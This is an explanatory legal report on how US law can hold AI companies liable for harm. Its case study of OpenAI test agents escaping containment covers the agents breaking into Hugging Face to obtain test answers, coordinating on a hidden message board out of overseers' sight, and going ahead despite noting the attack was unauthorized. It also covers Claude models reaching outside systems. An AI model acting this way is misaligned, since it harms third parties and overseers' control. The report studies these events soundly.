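# Why US law struggles to hold AI companies accountable for harm, and the remedies proposed

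## How US law can reach an AI company

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes harm in the United States, the company behind it is held accountable, if at all, mostly under laws that legislators and judges made for other things, such as faulty drugs, false advertising, road accidents and computer break-ins. A prosecutor, a regulator or the injured person has to fit the event into one of those older categories, and the fit is sometimes poor. An accountability gap occurs when an AI system causes harm and no existing rule reliably holds its developer, the company that trained the model, responsible.

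People who say the law has such a gap may mean either of two things. Some mean that no rule applies. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, who warned that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, could do things that would be crimes for a human, "and yet no one ..." Others mean that rules apply but seldom have much effect, because a case takes years, costs too much or depends on evidence that only the company holds. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) is closer to this view. It argues that negligence law already covers developers of the most capable models, but gives many reasons why it will deter them too little. A legislature, or an unusually bold court, would have to supply a missing rule, but if a rule exists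 and is only hard to use, changing who has to prove what may be enough.

The Trump administration wants to rely on existing liability law, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI czar David Sacks argue would work better than new rules (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). The legal experts in the article were less sure, because few precedents establish who pays for damage done by a rogue AI agent or how careful a developer must be.

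As of early December 2026, no general federal statute sets liability for AI harm. The Fulcrum's *Who's Responsible When AI Causes Harm?*, a policy brief from earlier in the year, describes a patchwork of state laws instead. The main AI-specific law Congress has passed, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, is the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid report. Several senators from both parties want much broader legislation that would impose civil and criminal liability on both the makers and the users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. In a letter of 19 November 2026, Senator Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, complained that the Senate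 was "acting too slowly" and asked for clear rules to hold AI companies accountable. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported that AI bills were still in committee in December and that attention had already turned to the Congress that convenes in January.

### Four routes to a consequence

An invented case illustrates what the older laws can do. A man asks a general-purpose chatbot how much of his new heart medicine to take. The chatbot tells him to take ten times the dose on the label. He takes that dose and spends two weeks in hospital. The company that trained the model also runs the chatbot.

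Criminal prosecution is the harshest route and the least likely here. A conviction can bring fines, payments to the victim and a period of court supervision; a company cannot go to prison, though its employees can. Prosecutors have to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, and most serious crimes also require a guilty state of mind. Nobody at the company meant the man to take a tenfold dose, so a charge would probably need evidence that staff knew of the fault and recklessly left it in place. (The main federal hacking law has an intent requirement that causes similar trouble when an agent breaks into a computer.)

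Federal agencies can act without proving a crime, but only within the powers that Congress gave them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. It can order a company to stop a practice and seek civil penalties for breaking an existing order or a specific rule, but usually not for a first breach of the general ban. If the company had advertised its chatbot as a dependable source of medical advice, the FTC could call the advertising deceptive. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, so it might be able to act on a dosing error, but a chatbot that nobody promotes for medical use may not be a device at all. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026) notes that the FDA places generative AI products on a "spectrum", from those outside its authority to those at the centre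 of its oversight, and admits that this has confused users. The White House can also apply less formal pressure. On 9 October 2026 its new Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, and threatened consequences that Eastland describes as unspecified.

State attorneys general can use consumer-protection law, which is broader. Every state has a statute against deceptive business practices, and many of these statutes also ban unfair or unconscionable ones. Where the ban isn't limited to a list of specific acts, an attorney general can apply it to almost any industry. The usual remedies are court orders to change a practice, civil penalties and refunds to consumers. An attorney general could act on the heart-medicine answer without waiting for the man to sue, and could collect similar complaints from other users to show a pattern. Many of these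 statutes also let consumers sue.

Of the four routes, only a private lawsuit exists chiefly to compensate the victim. A court can award the man compensation for his losses and, if the company behaved badly enough, punitive damages, an additional sum meant to punish and deter. Congress has created no general right to sue over AI harm, so plaintiffs turn to tort law, the largely judge-made state law of civil wrongs. They rely above all on negligence, which *Negligence & AI* (Och, 2026) calls flexible and familiar to courts.

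### What a negligence claim requires

The man would have to prove that the company owed him a duty of care, that it broke the duty, that the breach caused his injury, and that he suffered damage of a kind the law compensates.

Duty is usually easy to establish when the injury is physical. Everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that a company owes this duty to anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract. The company would probably also owe it to a relative who took the same dose on the man's word. The duty is narrower when the harm is only emotional or reputational.

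Breach means falling below the standard of care, which is what a reasonable company would have done, given what a precaution costs and how much harm it would prevent. No single federal benchmark defines that standard for AI. Och, a litigator at the law firm Hogan Lovells, expects courts to assemble one from industry practice, internal policies, voluntary frameworks and expert witnesses. If other chatbots check doses against a drug reference and this one did not, the omission would count against the company. An internal policy that promised such a check might also count against it if staff never built the check. The company would reply that no settled practice existed when it released the model, and that the man's lawyers are judging it with hindsight. Breaking a safety statute is strong evidence of negligence, but a company that obeys one can still be found negligent, because compliance is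 ordinarily only evidence of care.

Causation has two parts, and the first requires the man to show that the chatbot's answer was a but-for cause, one without which the harm would not have happened. A saved conversation showing the tenfold dose would help him considerably. Without one, he would have trouble proving what the chatbot told him, because the same model can give different answers to slightly different questions, and the company may have updated it several times since. He may not have to explain how the model produced the answer. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that a court can infer fault from a self-driving car running a red light without examining the underlying data. A tenfold dose could plausibly support the same inference, though a judge could find medical advice less clear-cut than a traffic signal.

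The answer must also be a proximate cause, linked closely and foreseeably enough to the injury. Courts tend to ask whether the general type of harm was foreseeable, and everyone in the industry knows that chatbots invent facts, so the company would have a weak argument that nobody could have predicted this particular mistake. Its argument would be stronger if someone else's choice came between the answer and the injury, for example if a relative had asked for the dose in order to poison the man. Courts may treat a deliberate act like that as an intervening cause that breaks the chain of causation, although van der Merwe and colleagues think the modern trend is to do so only where the misuse was unforeseeable. They add that foreseeability is a flexible concept. Some courts have shielded gun makers even from claims over misuse that anyone could have foreseen, partly because the courts thought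 such liability undesirable, and states could split over AI in the same way.

Damage is easy to show here, in hospital bills, lost wages and pain. It is much harder to show for a harm such as election interference, which is hard to tie to any one person's injury or property loss. A company that took reasonable care is not liable for negligence, however serious the injury. Much of the disagreement is over whether this is a gap in the law or the intended result.

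### How product liability differs

Product liability focuses on the product a company sold rather than on the company's conduct. The plaintiff must prove that the product had a defect in its manufacture, design or warnings, and that the defect caused the injury. Liability is strict in the sense that the maker can owe damages even if it was careful. The man could argue that a chatbot that answers dosing questions without consulting a drug reference is defectively designed, or that the screen should have warned him to check the label.

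In practice, product liability claims often resemble negligence claims. Some product liability rules are strict and others are much like negligence, and the mix varies by state. In many states, a plaintiff who claims a design was defective must prove that a safer, workable design was available, which involves most of the same argument about reasonable care.

Courts must also decide whether a chatbot is a "product". They traditionally kept product liability rules for tangible things such as cars and drugs, and treated software as a service or as a vehicle for ideas. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues thought the most common answer for software was still no, unless it came inside a physical product. By August 2026 the Congressional Research Service could cite courts that had treated software as a product where it reflected the developer's own design, the developer mass-marketed it, and the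 harm came from functions under the developer's control. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a chatbot that plays fictional characters, a federal district court let product claims proceed where they rested on design, such as an alleged lack of age checks, and dismissed the parts that rested on what the chatbot expressed. That distinction could decide the case of the man with the heart medicine, because a court might treat the sentence giving the wrong dose as expression, while the missing dose check is a design choice.

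The same court allowed claims against Google as the alleged supplier of the underlying language model, on the theory that it had made a component. This matters whenever there is a deployer, a business that uses someone else's model in its own product or work, between the developer and the victim. If a pharmacy chain had offered the chatbot under its own name, the man could try to sue both companies, and he might well start with the pharmacy because it is nearer to the harm. Arnold (2023) warned in *AI Insight Forum*, a statement to the Senate from the research group LawAI, that this tendency to sue the nearer company would burden smaller firms with less power to prevent the harm, and that rich developers could use contracts to push the cost onto them.

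An older form of strict liability covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. Courts are slow to add new activities to this category. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that under current law, courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful.

### Defenses that can end a claim early

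A well-founded claim can still fail for reasons that have little to do with how the chatbot behaved. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, shields online services from liability for content that others supply. For example, it would protect a forum where a stranger had posted the tenfold dose. Arnold argued that Section 230 does not cover generative models because they create their own content, but still asked Congress to clarify this in the law because the current text leaves room for doubt.

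In a First Amendment defense, the company argues that the chatbot's answers are constitutionally protected speech and that a damages award would punish the company for them.

Federal law sometimes overrides state law, which is called preemption. Whether it does can depend on the federal statute involved, as shown by suits against health insurers over AI tools that allegedly helped deny coverage. Two district courts held that the Medicare statute preempted patients' state consumer-protection claims against private Medicare plans, but not some other claims, such as breach of contract. Another court held that the federal law on employer health plans did not preempt similar claims. All of these cases were ongoing when the Congressional Research Service described them in August 2026.

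An arbitration clause is a contract term that sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, commonly with a ban on class actions. Users often accept one when they sign up for a service. If the man had accepted one, he might never get before a judge or jury. A prosecutor or an attorney general has not agreed to the clause, so either can still go to court.

### The stages of a lawsuit

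A civil case begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff sets out what happened and which laws the defendant broke. The man can name several companies in the complaint and find out later which of them controlled the risk. The defendant usually answers with a motion to dismiss. To rule on the motion, the judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would support a valid claim. Many of the disputes over Section 230, free speech and the meaning of "product" take place at this stage. A plaintiff who survives the motion has won only the right to continue the case.

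The next stage is discovery, the compulsory exchange of documents and sworn testimony. It may be the most valuable stage for a plaintiff suing an AI company, because the company holds the test results, incident logs and internal warnings. It is also expensive for both sides. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a company that fears discovery has a perverse incentive not to investigate or write down the risks of its models.

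After discovery, either side can ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial on the ground that no important fact is in dispute. Otherwise the case goes to trial, where a jury usually decides whether the company took reasonable care, and the loser can appeal. The final judgment may come years, sometimes decades, after the complaint, so a court might be deciding what was reasonable for a model that its developer withdrew long before.

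The vast majority of viable tort claims end in a settlement, which the parties can reach at any stage. A settlement may pay the victim well, and the prospect of one can make a company more careful, but a settlement leaves no ruling for later plaintiffs to rely on. Most of the suits over health-related AI that the Congressional Research Service surveyed in August 2026 were in their early phases, and none had produced a finding on the merits.

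## The OpenAI–Hugging Face breach and the limits of hacking law

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. Hacking law is the obvious law to apply, but liability under it depends on what a person intended. OpenAI says nobody there intended the break-in or knew of it until it was over.

### The breaches

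Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July it announced that it had detected an intruder in the systems that run its live service. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack carried out from start to finish by an autonomous AI agent, in more than 17,000 recorded actions. The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the models and datasets it offers to the public. It rebuilt the affected machines, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the incident to law enforcement, but it did not yet know whose agent it was.

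On 21 July OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said the agents were its own. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had been testing how well its models could hack. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable research model that OpenAI never meant to release. To measure the models' full abilities, staff had left off the filters that stop the public versions from pursuing dangerous cyber activity. OpenAI had tried to isolate the test from the internet, but the agents got out through a previously unknown software flaw. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in to get them.

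OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gave a fuller account on 26 August. It dated the first unintended internet access to 26 May, during earlier training runs, whereas early reports had dated the escape to 9 July. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, along with an agent using a message board that agents had improvised to communicate with each other. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity had knocked out an internal service, OpenAI opened a security incident, closed some of the holes and then restarted the hacking tests. The company wrote that the leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board or grasp what it meant. Agents began using exposed Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and had spread through several of Hugging Face's systems by 12 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and staff connected the activity to Hugging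 Face the next day.

On 30 July, Anthropic likewise disclosed that its Claude models had gained access to the production systems of three outside organizations during hacking tests. *AI Gone Rogue*, a legal alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), reports that Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration that left some test environments connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no access. Anthropic discovered the break-ins when OpenAI's announcement prompted it to review its test records. Two of the three organizations had not noticed the break-ins.

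Experts in Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) say the two companies' cases are not equally serious, and the law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned that anyone who treats them as the same will fix the wrong things. Anthropic's staff seem to have made a setup error, whereas OpenAI's staff deliberately switched off safeguards and resumed testing after a security incident. This difference also matters in court, because OpenAI's conduct would give a plaintiff a much stronger case.

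### Who accessed the computers, and who intended to

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it. It covers practically any computer connected to the internet. Hugging Face had not authorized the agents' access, and the agents took data, so those parts of the offense are easy to show. In *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), the London law firm Mishcon de Reya wrote that the conduct would probably fall under the CFAA if a human had done it. But prosecutors cannot charge an AI agent, because it is not a legal person. They would have to show that OpenAI or one of its employees intentionally accessed the computers.

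Access is the easier of the two, because a person can access a computer through a program. The leading case is *United States v. Morris* (1991). In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-replicating program that spread through university, government and military computers and did far more damage than he had planned. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction, holding that the law at the time required prosecutors to prove that he intended the unauthorized access, but not the damage.

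Cohen and colleagues cite *Morris* in support of a case against OpenAI, and it shows that a defendant can be guilty when his program keeps running without further direction. On intent, though, it may help OpenAI, because Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, while OpenAI set up its test to keep the agents away from them. The alert's other precedent, *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), has the same weakness. The court found that car owners had adequately alleged intent after a remote software update caused damage that Porsche had not wanted. But Porsche meant to send the update to the cars, and the court decided only that the owners' allegations were sufficient for the case to continue.

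Intent is harder to establish because a company has no mind of its own. Courts normally attribute to it the intentions of employees who act within their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. By OpenAI's account, no employee wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. Prosecutors might try to combine what different employees knew, as a federal appeals court allowed a jury to do in 1987 in a case against the Bank of New England. They could combine the knowledge of the team that saw internet access in May with that of the leaders who handled the July incident, but this would show only that the company knew its agents could get online. Courts have also been reluctant to combine several people's knowledge into an intent that none of them had.

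The agents' own records are another possible source of evidence of intent. The models write out their reasoning as they work, and one agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" before the group went ahead. If an employee had written that in an email, it would be damaging evidence of the company's state of mind. But no established rule lets a court treat a model's written reasoning as its developer's intention. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no court had yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

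Their main argument relies on a part of the CFAA that applies when someone "recklessly causes damage." They argue that running a powerful hacking model with its safeguards off and some route to the internet could amount to reckless disregard of a known risk. That may well be reckless, but the same clause applies only to a person who first "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization." Recklessness is enough for the damage but not for the access, so a company that was reckless about containing its model has not, by that alone, intentionally accessed the computers the model broke into.

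In 1986, Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in parts of the statute to spare people who stray into someone else's files by accident. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, tells the Attorney General to prioritize cases against anyone who uses AI to access or damage a computer illegally. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this leaves companies newly exposed to criminal and civil claims. The order can make an investigation more likely, but it cannot remove intent as an element of the crime.

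On the facts made public, a CFAA conviction of OpenAI looks unlikely. Evidence that staff had watched agents enter an outsider's systems and let them continue would change that. Mishcon de Reya expects the next company to have more trouble claiming that it could not have foreseen such a breach. That will matter more in a negligence case than in a prosecution, because a company can foresee a break-in without intending it. Discussing the United Kingdom's similar 1990 hacking statute, the firm also asks whether recklessly or negligently releasing a system that can do serious cyber harm should be an offense. Such an offense would fit OpenAI's conduct much better than the CFAA does.

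### What Hugging Face could sue for

The CFAA also lets a person who suffers damage or loss sue for compensation. The loss usually has to reach $5,000 within a year, and the cost of investigating and repairing a breach counts, so Hugging Face could probably meet this threshold. It would still have to prove a violation, including intentional access, though to the lower civil standard of proof. The civil provision also excludes claims for the negligent design or manufacture of software, and a court might well treat a complaint about a badly built test environment as such a claim.

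An ordinary negligence claim does not require proof of intent. Hugging Face would argue that a reasonable developer runs hacking agents without their usual safeguards only if it is sure they cannot escape. OpenAI could fairly respond that removing the filters was not careless in itself, because a test of a model's full abilities has to leave it free to use them. The dispute would then be about containment, and OpenAI's August account gives Hugging Face considerable evidence on that point. Staff had seen disallowed internet access in May, and the company restarted the tests in July without understanding what had gone wrong.

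The choice of test might also count against OpenAI. It included 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had reported a few months earlier that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. Hugging Face could argue that an agent with hacking skills, an impossible task and a habit of cheating was a foreseeable danger to anyone who might hold the answers.

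OpenAI would say that nobody foresaw the breach. Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, found it hard to imagine that the company expected its agents to escape, let alone carry out such a sophisticated plan. By the end of that month, the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) was telling clients that it was now only a matter of time before an agent went rogue, but a jury would have to judge OpenAI by what it knew before the breach. OpenAI could also point out that its competitor Anthropic had similar trouble, and that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported another incident on 4 August. These incidents would be evidence of common practice but not a complete defense, because American courts have held since the 1930s that a whole industry can be careless.

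Even if Hugging Face proved carelessness, it might recover little. Arnold and Llerena say the financial harm was limited and nobody was physically hurt. Courts generally do not allow negligence claims for purely economic loss, meaning lost money that does not result from an injury or damage to the plaintiff's property. In 2019 the Supreme Court of California, OpenAI's home state, applied this rule to deny compensation to businesses that had lost customers when a huge gas leak drove people out of the area, although the loss was real and easy to foresee. Hugging Face would have to argue that the agents damaged its property when they compromised machines that it then had to rebuild. Staff time and forensic fees would be harder to fit into that argument. OpenAI could also try to reduce any award by pointing to the security weaknesses that let the agents in, which Hugging Face has since fixed.

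A third possibility is to treat OpenAI like an employer. Employers are liable for the wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even when the employer was careful. The comparison is attractive because the agents were trying to complete a task that OpenAI had set. If an employee broke into a competitor's office to finish an assignment, the employer might still be liable even if it had forbidden burglary. But an employer is liable under this rule only if someone else has committed a wrong, and an AI agent cannot legally commit one because it is not a person. A court would have to extend the doctrine and decide how to judge whether software had behaved reasonably.

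Product liability is a poor fit because OpenAI never put the research model on sale. But the case avoids the common difficulty of dividing liability between a model's developer and its business customers. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel, told Axios that companies that host and deploy a model may deserve a share of the liability when their choices contribute to the harm. Here, OpenAI built the model, ran it and designed the test, so it has no business customer to blame.

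### A victim that has not sued

These claims belong to Hugging Face, which has shown little interest in suing. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, thanked the OpenAI team and called it "quite mind-blowing that all of this happened autonomously!" OpenAI's July announcement included another friendly statement from him, and OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its restricted program for cyber defenders. A lawsuit would damage a useful relationship, cost a great deal, and let OpenAI's lawyers examine Hugging Face's own security failures during discovery. Hugging Face could still change its mind, since the CFAA generally gives a victim two years to sue.

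A victim is entitled to forgo compensation, but negligence law is also supposed to make companies more careful, and it cannot do that if the only possible plaintiff does not sue. Some victims may not know they have a claim. Two of the organizations in Anthropic's case learned of the intrusion only because Anthropic looked for it and disclosed it. According to Arnold and Llerena, state AI safety laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report its own breach.

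Public authorities do not need the victim's permission to act. Hugging Face contacted law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, and more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents. But the first lawsuit to become widely known came from an organization whose computers had not been accessed.

### LASST v. OpenAI

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that the suit appears to be the first public attempt to hold an AI developer liable for harm done by its rogue systems. LASST alleges that about 1,200 agents communicated through the hidden channel and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

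The suit combines two California laws. The first, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone else to access it. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST also accuses OpenAI of taking data and of introducing a "computer contaminant," the law's term for malicious code. The wording about causing access helps LASST because it fits a company whose software gained the access. But generally only the owner or lessee of the computers or data can sue under this law, and LASST is neither.

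LASST therefore sued under the second law, the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A plaintiff can show that a practice was unlawful by showing that it violated almost any other law, but the plaintiff must itself have suffered an injury involving a loss of money or property. Private plaintiffs can get only court orders and the return of money under this law, not damages, which LASST does not seek.

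LASST says that it was injured because it had to spend time on the breach. Its employees gave three briefings on the incident, to audiences that included regulators, and it says this took "dozens of hours of work" away from its other projects. The argument has some support in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where California's Supreme Court held that an organization can sue if it spent resources responding to a practice that threatened its existing mission, provided that the spending was separate from the litigation. The medical association had put staff time into helping doctors deal with an insurer's policy. OpenAI can reply that LASST explains AI risks to regulators anyway, and that its lawyers were preparing a case when they studied the breach. The outcome may depend on records of who worked on what, and when.

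Proving knowledge is the larger obstacle. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, describes two versions of the allegation. In one, the agents "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face without permission. LASST can support this by quoting the agents' reasoning, including a remark that the plan was "clearly infrastructure hacking," but it still needs a legal rule that attributes the agents' knowledge to OpenAI. In the other, OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness." The US Supreme Court defined willful blindness in a 2011 patent case as believing that a fact is very probably true and deliberately avoiding confirmation, so carelessness does not qualify.

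LASST's best evidence on this point is the May observations and the restart in July, which show that some staff knew agents had reached the internet. OpenAI's published account does not show that anyone knew, or strongly suspected, that agents would enter Hugging Face's systems. Internal messages might show this, and LASST could demand them if the case reaches discovery.

The complaint also argues that making outsiders bear the consequences of OpenAI's unsafe decisions is an "unfair" business practice, whether or not it is also unlawful. This second theory may avoid the problem because it does not necessarily require proof that anyone knew about a particular break-in. California courts have used several tests for unfairness, one of which weighs a practice's harm against its usefulness. A judge would still have to decide how an AI laboratory should run its tests, and might prefer to leave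 that to the legislature.

LASST wants a court order forbidding OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorization, directly or through its agents. It also wants an end to what it calls unfair practices that threaten serious public harm. Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, told Lotz that such an order could push OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop AI. As evidence that the danger continues, the complaint lists other intrusions, including one in May at RubyGems, a software distribution service, and others at Australian government websites. OpenAI can answer that it has since isolated its test environments better and tightened internet access.

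The first request is weakly worded. An order against "knowingly" causing access would mostly repeat existing law, and if agents broke out again, OpenAI could again say that it did not know. The order would still let a court hold OpenAI in contempt and fine it for disobeying, without a new lawsuit. An order with specific containment rules would do more, but LASST would have to persuade a judge to write and supervise them.

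In a statement reported the day after the filing, OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach "a serious incident" and the suit "completely without merit" (Ordonez and Zahn, 2026, *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*). In early October 2026, the case was at the complaint stage. OpenAI could challenge at the outset whether LASST itself was injured, before any court considers what OpenAI's staff knew.

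### California's ban on blaming the AI

LASST also relies on AB 316, a California law in force since 1 January 2026. Under this law, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm." The law covers developers and deployers, and the complaint describes OpenAI as both.

AB 316 is most useful on causation. In a California civil case, it bars OpenAI from arguing, as it otherwise might, that the agents chose on their own to attack Hugging Face and that their choice was an intervening cause.

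AB 316 does not create a new right to sue or make developers strictly liable. If Hugging Face sued for negligence, it would still have to prove a duty, carelessness, causation and a kind of loss that the law compensates. OpenAI could still present evidence that it took reasonable care, that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly at fault. In practice, the forbidden and permitted arguments may be hard to tell apart. OpenAI could not argue that its agents, rather than the company, caused the harm, but it could argue that no reasonable company would have expected agents to do what they did.

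AB 316 may help LASST less than the complaint suggests. Under the computer-access law, LASST must prove knowing conduct before OpenAI needs any defense. When OpenAI says that nobody at the company knew, it is denying part of LASST's case, which AB 316 does not clearly forbid. LASST can reply that this is the barred excuse under another name. AB 316 also refers to harm "to the plaintiff," so OpenAI may object that the agents harmed Hugging Face, not LASST, which chose how to spend its own time. Because AB 316 is a state rule for civil cases, it does not fill the gap over intent in a federal prosecution.

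### Klonick's objection to "rogue AI"

Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University, thinks the focus on autonomy is a mistake. In July, OpenAI described models so capable and persistent that they broke out of a secure environment. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed*, Klonick (2026) reads this account as both an apology and an advertisement. She argues that the company presented a failure of its own controls as proof of its models' power, and that people who fear AI repeated the account because it suited them too. She does not claim that OpenAI staged the breach.

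Klonick worries about the laws that would follow the breach. The day after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran presented the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require large AI companies to report safety incidents and to be able to shut down their systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. She argues that a kill switch is a remedy for machines that are too powerful, whereas the problem here was a company that disabled its safeguards, contained its test badly and exposed an outsider to harm. She prefers mandatory incident reports, independent audits of containment, security standards for internal testing and liability rules for harm to third parties. Most existing and proposed AI rules do not cover models that a company uses only internally, and this breach began during internal use. She also warns that a poor choice now would be hard to reverse, citing website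 cookie notices as an example.

Later evidence supports much of Klonick's argument. She wrote on 29 July. The next day, Anthropic disclosed that a setup error had left some of its tests connected to the internet, and about a month later OpenAI admitted that staff had seen warning signs in May. But her conclusion that the models escaped because "someone left the door open" fits Anthropic better than OpenAI, whose agents found flaws that nobody had known about. In its August account, OpenAI also attributed part of the behavior to training, which had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating. Better containment would not fix that, but a company also chooses its training methods, and a court can ask whether those choices were careless.

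Her argument also implies, though she does not say so, that the more extraordinary the escape sounds, the more easily OpenAI can claim in court that no reasonable company could have foreseen it. A plaintiff would do better to stress that OpenAI saw its agents online in May and restarted the tests in July.

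## California's SB 53 and similar state safety laws

Klonick prefers mandatory incident reports to a kill switch, and California already requires such reports under the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. But a California official said in August that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face breach.

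### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 is a compromise that mostly requires companies to write down how they manage risk and then follow what they wrote. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, after vetoing SB 1047, a stronger bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, in 2024. According to Mission Local, SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits and a kill switch. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that SB 53 starts by collecting evidence from companies because legislators could lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave the public exposed if they wait.

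SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

A large frontier developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it tests for catastrophic risk, how it responds to the results and how it protects its unreleased models from theft. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only incidents in which a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack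 or serious crime without human supervision, or evades control.

Any frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, and large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments. Large developers must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The act protects employees responsible for addressing these risks when they report dangers or violations.

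Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which depends on how serious the violation is and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Late amendments cut that maximum from $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but owes no penalty under the act.

The maximum fine for each violation, $1 million, is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to owe it. For OpenAI, which reportedly had about $13 billion in revenue in 2025, it is less than 0.01%. Several violations could add up to more, and a public finding that a company broke a safety law would also hurt its reputation. But the fine alone is unlikely to change what a leading developer does.

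Victims get none of this money. Wiener's office said in a California Senate press release that SB 53 creates no new liability for harm caused by AI. The act may still help plaintiffs, because a company that breaks its published framework gives them evidence of negligence.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 closely follow California's SB 53. FPF's June 2026 comparison, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, found that both give companies less time to report and allow larger fines than the California law. SB 315 was then awaiting the governor's signature, but by 22 October AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) listed all three laws as enacted.

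| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Enacted, not yet in force | Enacted |
| Effective date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 under the state's default rule, unless the act sets another date |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |
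| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Required for large developers |

The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard, wherever they are based. If so, the 72-hour deadline may become normal in California too, unless Congress overrides the state laws. All three states also define a critical safety incident in the same words, so any weakness in that definition applies in all three.

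### Whether OpenAI had to report the breach

Arnold and Llerena compared the July breach with each part of that definition. Three kinds of incident count only if they cause actual harm. One is when someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Another is loss of control over a model. In both cases, the incident must kill or injure someone. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody was physically hurt.

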